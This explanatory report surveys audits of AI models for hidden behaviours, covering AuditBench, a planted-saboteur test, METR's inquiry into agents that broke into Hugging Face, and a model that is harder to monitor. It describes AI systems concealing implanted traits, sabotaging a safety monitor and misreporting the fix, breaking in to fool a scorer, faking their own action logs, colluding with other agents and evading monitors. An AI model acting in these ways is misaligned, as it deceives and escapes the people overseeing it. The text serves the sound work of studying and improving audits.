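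The 56 models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain circumstances. The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the researchers could repeat every audit 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

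### A reviewer that flatters one company's staff

One of the behaviours resembles a conflict of interest in professional advice. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic (where several of the study's authors work) and treats everyone else normally. An auditor who asked it to comment on a draft, without mentioning an employer, would see nothing odd.

Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways, with demonstrations and with documents. For the demonstrations, they told another model to play PRISM-4 with the behaviour and held 3,000 short conversations with it, some meant to bring the behaviour out and others to test its limits. They trained Llama on these and on 3,000 ordinary conversations, so that it would behave normally most of the time. For the documents, they generated 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which researchers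 had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

At this stage, models trained on documents confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on demonstrations on about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of the project. The researchers therefore collected confessions through questioning, role-play and trickery, and rewrote them as answers that did not reveal the behaviour. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half also saw the original confessions, marked as answers to avoid, and their confession rates fell to about 1% or 2%. This training rewards models for not disclosing their behaviour, as does an audit that checks only the factors a model reports.

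The auditing agent could always chat with the model and add to the model's instructions. With chat alone, it rarely discovered the favouritism. It succeeded with a tool that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A helper model invents up to 100 situations, and the model under audit writes a user's message for each. In some of these messages, the imagined users described themselves as "working at Anthropic on AI safety". The agent then posed as users from Anthropic and from other AI companies, and found that the model treated the two groups differently.

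With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the one trained on demonstrations, when both had learned by imitation to conceal it. The result for demonstrations is surprising because that training scored only the assistant's replies, yet the model could still reproduce the kind of user in its training conversations.

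The agent's last step was a counterfactual test that varied the user's employer. Anyone with chat access could have run the same test, but only if they had thought to vary the employer, an idea the agent got from the tool.

### How often each tool worked

After each investigation, the agent could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. Across all 56 models, the agent succeeded this often:

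| Tools, in addition to chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
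| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

All of these tools except steering are black-box. Most of the improvement came from the helper, because the three techniques were no better than chat when the agent used them alone. In two-thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it.

Different tools also find different behaviours, which an average hides. One implanted behaviour is agreeing with users even when they are wrong, which would be a serious fault in an adviser. The agent found it in 17 of 64 audits with chat alone and in 41 of 64 with Petri's summaries of long conversations. For another behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, the summaries reduced successes from 60 to 37. The agent tended to pursue whatever appeared in the summaries, and it questioned the model about a third as often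 as without them.

The white-box tools were of four kinds:

- **Steering** adds a pattern to the model's internal activity, to push it towards honesty or confession. The study tested one version for each.
- **Sparse autoencoders** break that activity down into features that researchers can label, such as "AI governance".
- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to describe another model's activity in words.
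- **The logit lens** shows which words the model would produce if its computation stopped partway through.

Their usefulness depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The table compares the average of all five white-box tools with chat alone:

| Behaviour learned from | Concealment learned from | Change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten answers | Up 6.7 points |
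| Demonstrations | Rewritten answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Rewritten answers and marked confessions | Down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Rewritten answers and marked confessions | Down 3.8 points |

White-box tools clearly helped with one document-trained model that had learned to disparage proposals to regulate AI. Using chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about regulation and criticism of government, asked about specific policies, and succeeded in 8 of 16. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. But two of the black-box tools with helpers reached 15, so even in this case finding the behaviour did not require looking inside the model.

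### Why reading the internals helped less

Black-box tools give the auditor sentences, and one such as "I work at Anthropic" is almost a hypothesis. Feature labels from an autoencoder need more interpretation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only recognised the test cases. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues describe this as a gap between tools that produce evidence and agents that can use it. They expect the gap may narrow as agents improve, and the agent here, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model.

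The autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens were also limited to activity from the same 50 general prompts. If a behaviour appears only when the user works for a certain company, the model may not represent it while answering those prompts. An auditor who already suspected that the company triggered the behaviour could use more relevant prompts, but would then have little need for the readings.

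Steering had a worse problem, because models steered towards honesty often produced false admissions of misalignment, and the agent wasted time following them up. Researchers make an "honesty vector" by contrasting honest and dishonest answers, but steering with it doesn't guarantee that what the model writes is true. An auditor who relied on these admissions could report behaviour that the model never shows.

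*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better version of steering, which found 83% to 91% of the behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. That is at least as good as the best black-box tool's 83% to 87% in the same kind of model, although the figures come from different experiments. The ranking of white-box and black-box tools in AuditBench therefore depends partly on how well each tool was built. The published test of the new steering covers only document-trained models, which were already easier to audit.

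### Documents and demonstrations

Models trained on documents learn the behaviour from written descriptions of it. Raw text completion has the model continue a text with no conversation around it, so it can produce text very like those documents. With a helper, this tool found 86.6% of behaviours in document-trained models with weaker concealment and 82.6% in those with stronger concealment. Its overall rate was 58%, which implies a rate of only about 31% in models trained on demonstrations.

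A model trained on demonstrations learns a habit, possibly without seeing any text that describes it. Its 9% confession rate shows that it can sometimes describe the behaviour anyway, but it has less text about it to repeat. The hardest models to audit combined demonstrations with the stronger concealment. On average, the tools found these models' behaviour in 22.2% of audits. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

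A bank's agent is probably more like the models trained on demonstrations. If it learned to leave postcodes out of its explanations, no training document would have stated that policy. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models, and they advise testing tools on models trained in several ways.

### Teams, agents and a planted saboteur

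AuditBench grew out of an exercise that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. This was encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to show how often such audits succeed, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. In another exercise that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

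Using AI agents instead of people made it possible to repeat audits. Bricken, Wang and colleagues' *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours by producing many suspicious conversations, which a person then had to read.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how much a human auditor contributes. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and used two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 conversations with each model, following Anthropic's pre-release audit procedure. Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

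Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The automated auditor's report and scores singled out only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the other two's incriminating conversations correctly, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained unrelated odd behaviour. Bowman found most of his evidence by reading the conversations that scored highest for misbehaviour. A bank's auditor who reads only the dashboard of an automated test could miss such evidence.

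In one of those conversations, a user asked the model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists, so they could no longer detect anything, and reported that it had "simplified the risk detector" and fixed the service. The report was deceptive, although the service would have stopped crashing. A manager who read it would have been satisfied, but the sabotage was visible in the edits.

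The models hadn't learned to hide their behaviour, as the paper's title indicates. One of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The test therefore supports only the claim that this kind of audit would probably catch a model that sabotages openly. It provides little evidence about whether the audit would catch a model that quietly does slightly worse work than it could.

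### What agents' reasoning revealed about their motives

All of these behaviours were planted. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had trained them to do this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

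The agents' reasoning suggested that they broke in mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, although from outside the break-in looked like an attempt to steal the test answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and they had already found another way to produce the required answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers.

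Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought the information would help many of them cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. The difference between these motives matters for fixing the problem, because guarding the answers more closely would have done little about agents that already had them.

The agents also falsified the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the records, about 7%, contained entries showing a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the investigators found were small tests. In the reasoning METR examined, the purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer rather than a person.

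The agents made little effort to alter their reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read that too. Auditors normally trust a log of actions more than a model's account of itself, but here some of the log was false and the reasoning explained why. One agent celebrated in its reasoning when a fake result appeared in place of the real one. This is a practical reason to store logs where the agent can't write to them.

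METR isn't sure why the agents didn't alter their reasoning. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train models on the content of their reasoning, so the agents never learned to adjust it for whoever might read it.

An agent's written statements deserve more credit when they incriminate the agent than when they excuse it, as with human witnesses. An agent trying to look innocent would be unlikely to write that it was planning to fake its log. The finding that agents meant to deceive only the scorer is weaker, because it depends on the agents not having stated any other motive.

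Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, though they didn't fully trust them. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to check, it suggested that the original account might have made the behaviour sound too serious. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis, but weren't confident they would have noticed any.

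The investigators also could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could read its reasons but not test them with a replay. The investigation did not cover how the agents acquired their motives in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, before the investigation began, METR had called for companies to investigate this after serious incidents, preferably with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

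### A model that gives less away

Evidence from models' reasoning may already be getting weaker. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, partly based on an AI review of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less "monitorable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

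Monitorability here means how much a model's reasoning reveals about its misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's system card (the developer's technical report) for its model Astra. According to the commentary, OpenAI measured monitorability with and without encouraging the model to evade monitoring, and its standard evaluations showed a decrease. OpenAI also says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. It found no sign of hidden messages there, which suggests that the model may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

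OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results can be true, but they are hard to interpret together. If the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour, less disclosure, or both. OpenAI concludes that the field needs ways to audit alignment that go beyond the model's reasoning.

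Changes in how developers build models could make that need more urgent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried most that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

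### Must an auditor look inside?

Some researchers conclude that white-box methods are the only real check on a model that misreports its reasons. If a model can control its stated reasoning, and can also recognise a test and behave well until it is over, neither its reasoning nor its outputs will reveal the deception. Only its internals would then distinguish it from an honest model. The failure of black-box methods to identify sandbagging models in 2025 fits this argument, as do OpenAI's results with Astra.

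White-box methods aren't always necessary. A counterfactual test can show that a model misreported a reason without examining its internals, as the planted hints in medical questions did. The agent that caught the model flattering Anthropic's researchers also used a counterfactual test. The argument for white-box methods is stronger when the auditor can't guess what to vary, can't reproduce the circumstances, or has reason to think that the model can detect when it is being tested.

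AuditBench shows that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee that an audit will find hidden behaviour either. White-box tools made the agent less successful on the models with stronger concealment, where, on this argument, they should matter most. The evidence covers only the tools of 2026 and one small auditing model, and it doesn't show that the information was missing from the internals.

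Others hold that no existing method, white-box or black-box, can certify that a model isn't deceptive. A clean audit can prove little. For example, suppose one in ten models has a hidden behaviour and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of hidden behaviours, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8%.

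Even these figures overstate how well a real audit would do, because the agent in AuditBench knew that each model had a planted behaviour and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a false accusation does harm. The sabotage exercise did include harmless models, and Bowman found enough warning signs in those models that a real audit would have had to investigate some of the signs.

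Repeating an audit can help if it missed the hidden behaviour by chance. But if the audit tool never produces the situation in which the behaviour appears, every run will miss it. Using different tools is more useful than repeating the same audit, though they can all miss the same behaviour.

An audit's catch rate on behaviour that researchers planted may not carry over to a model's real hidden behaviour. The model may behave differently when it detects an inspection, and what it hides may be unlike anything researchers have planted. It is fair to object that regulators don't demand certainty elsewhere. A drug maker, for example, tests a sample of vials and accepts a small risk of missing a crack. But that risk is easier to estimate, because a crack doesn't depend on whether anyone is inspecting the vial, and the catch rate measured on planted cracks carries over to real ones if they are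 similar.

The two positions are therefore compatible, because white-box methods may be necessary to catch some deceptive models and still be unable to show that a given model isn't deceptive. An auditor can truthfully certify a narrower claim, such as that a named set of tools found no hidden behaviour in the model and that the same tools find a known share of planted behaviours in similar models.

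### Planted faults and accidental ones

It is hard to judge how similar planted behaviours are to accidental ones. A planted behaviour is usually a single trait that can be described in a sentence. Earlier work by Minder and colleagues found that the extra training that implants it changes a small, recognisable part of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make their models easier to audit than ones whose faults developed gradually. But a model that picked up a fault by accident may not have learned to conceal it, in which case a simple question might expose it.

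The planted behaviour may also be weaker than the auditor assumes. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the Llama used in the main experiments. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen model. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have missed very little. The paper's own method, which retrains a limited part of the model to bring hidden behaviour out, worked on all seven. Because these models had already passed the screening, the result doesn't show how well the method would work on weaker or rarer behaviours.

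Besides their planted faults, some AuditBench models had an accidental one. They finished a reply and then made up the user's next message. The researchers scanned 11,060 audit records and found this in about 20% of them, nearly all from models with the stronger concealment training. A mistake in the training data caused the fault. On average, 11.2% of examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst affected model, the share of flagged replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

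Nobody had been looking for this fault. The scan found it because it checked records for any behaviour the researchers hadn't planted, and because the fault was frequent and easy to see. Finding the cause then required looking at the training data. A subtle preference for one bank's funds would have been much harder to spot in the same scan.

The only way to study accidental faults directly is to search models that people use. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on advanced models from six developers to see what harmful behaviour it could provoke. A search like this can prove that a behaviour exists, but it can't produce a success rate, because nobody has a list of the faults it should have found. Researchers who plant behaviours in a model do have such a list, but planted behaviours are somewhat less realistic than accidental faults.

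### Access in these audits and in regulated firms

Most regulated firms would have to audit with less access than these researchers had:

| Auditor | Had access to | Lacked |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench agent, chat only | Messages and added instructions | Raw text completion, internals |
| AuditBench agent, white-box tools | Chat and internal activity | Training data |
| Anthropic's human auditor | About 2,100 test conversations per model and the automated reports | Knowledge of which models were saboteurs |
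| METR's investigators | About 1,300 records with full reasoning, and OpenAI's researchers | The main model |
| A bank that rents its agent | Its own customers' files, logs and outcomes | Usually the internals and training data, and often the full reasoning |

Sheshadri and colleagues describe chat access as similar to what most commercial services offer. The three most successful tools are black-box, but they need control over how the conversation is formatted, which a rented service may not allow. For a bank that rents its model, the most relevant figure may therefore be the 35.5% for chat alone rather than the 58% for the best tool. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers could use all of the tools, including those that read the model's internals.

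The time and money available also differ. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over several visits and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. On several occasions, OpenAI also gave them more data when they asked. A regulator could perhaps obtain similar access after a serious failure, but few lenders could demand it from a vendor.

Treutlein and colleagues found that their saboteur models were hard to tell from harmless ones on most work unrelated to Anthropic, and that an auditor would need examples of the relevant work to separate them. For an agent that advises on loans or investments, those examples are in the bank's files. The developer can inspect the model but may never see the customers who trigger the behaviour, and the bank can't inspect the model. The audit most likely to find the fault therefore requires the vendor to run its tools on the bank's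 cases, or the bank to get enough access to run them itself.
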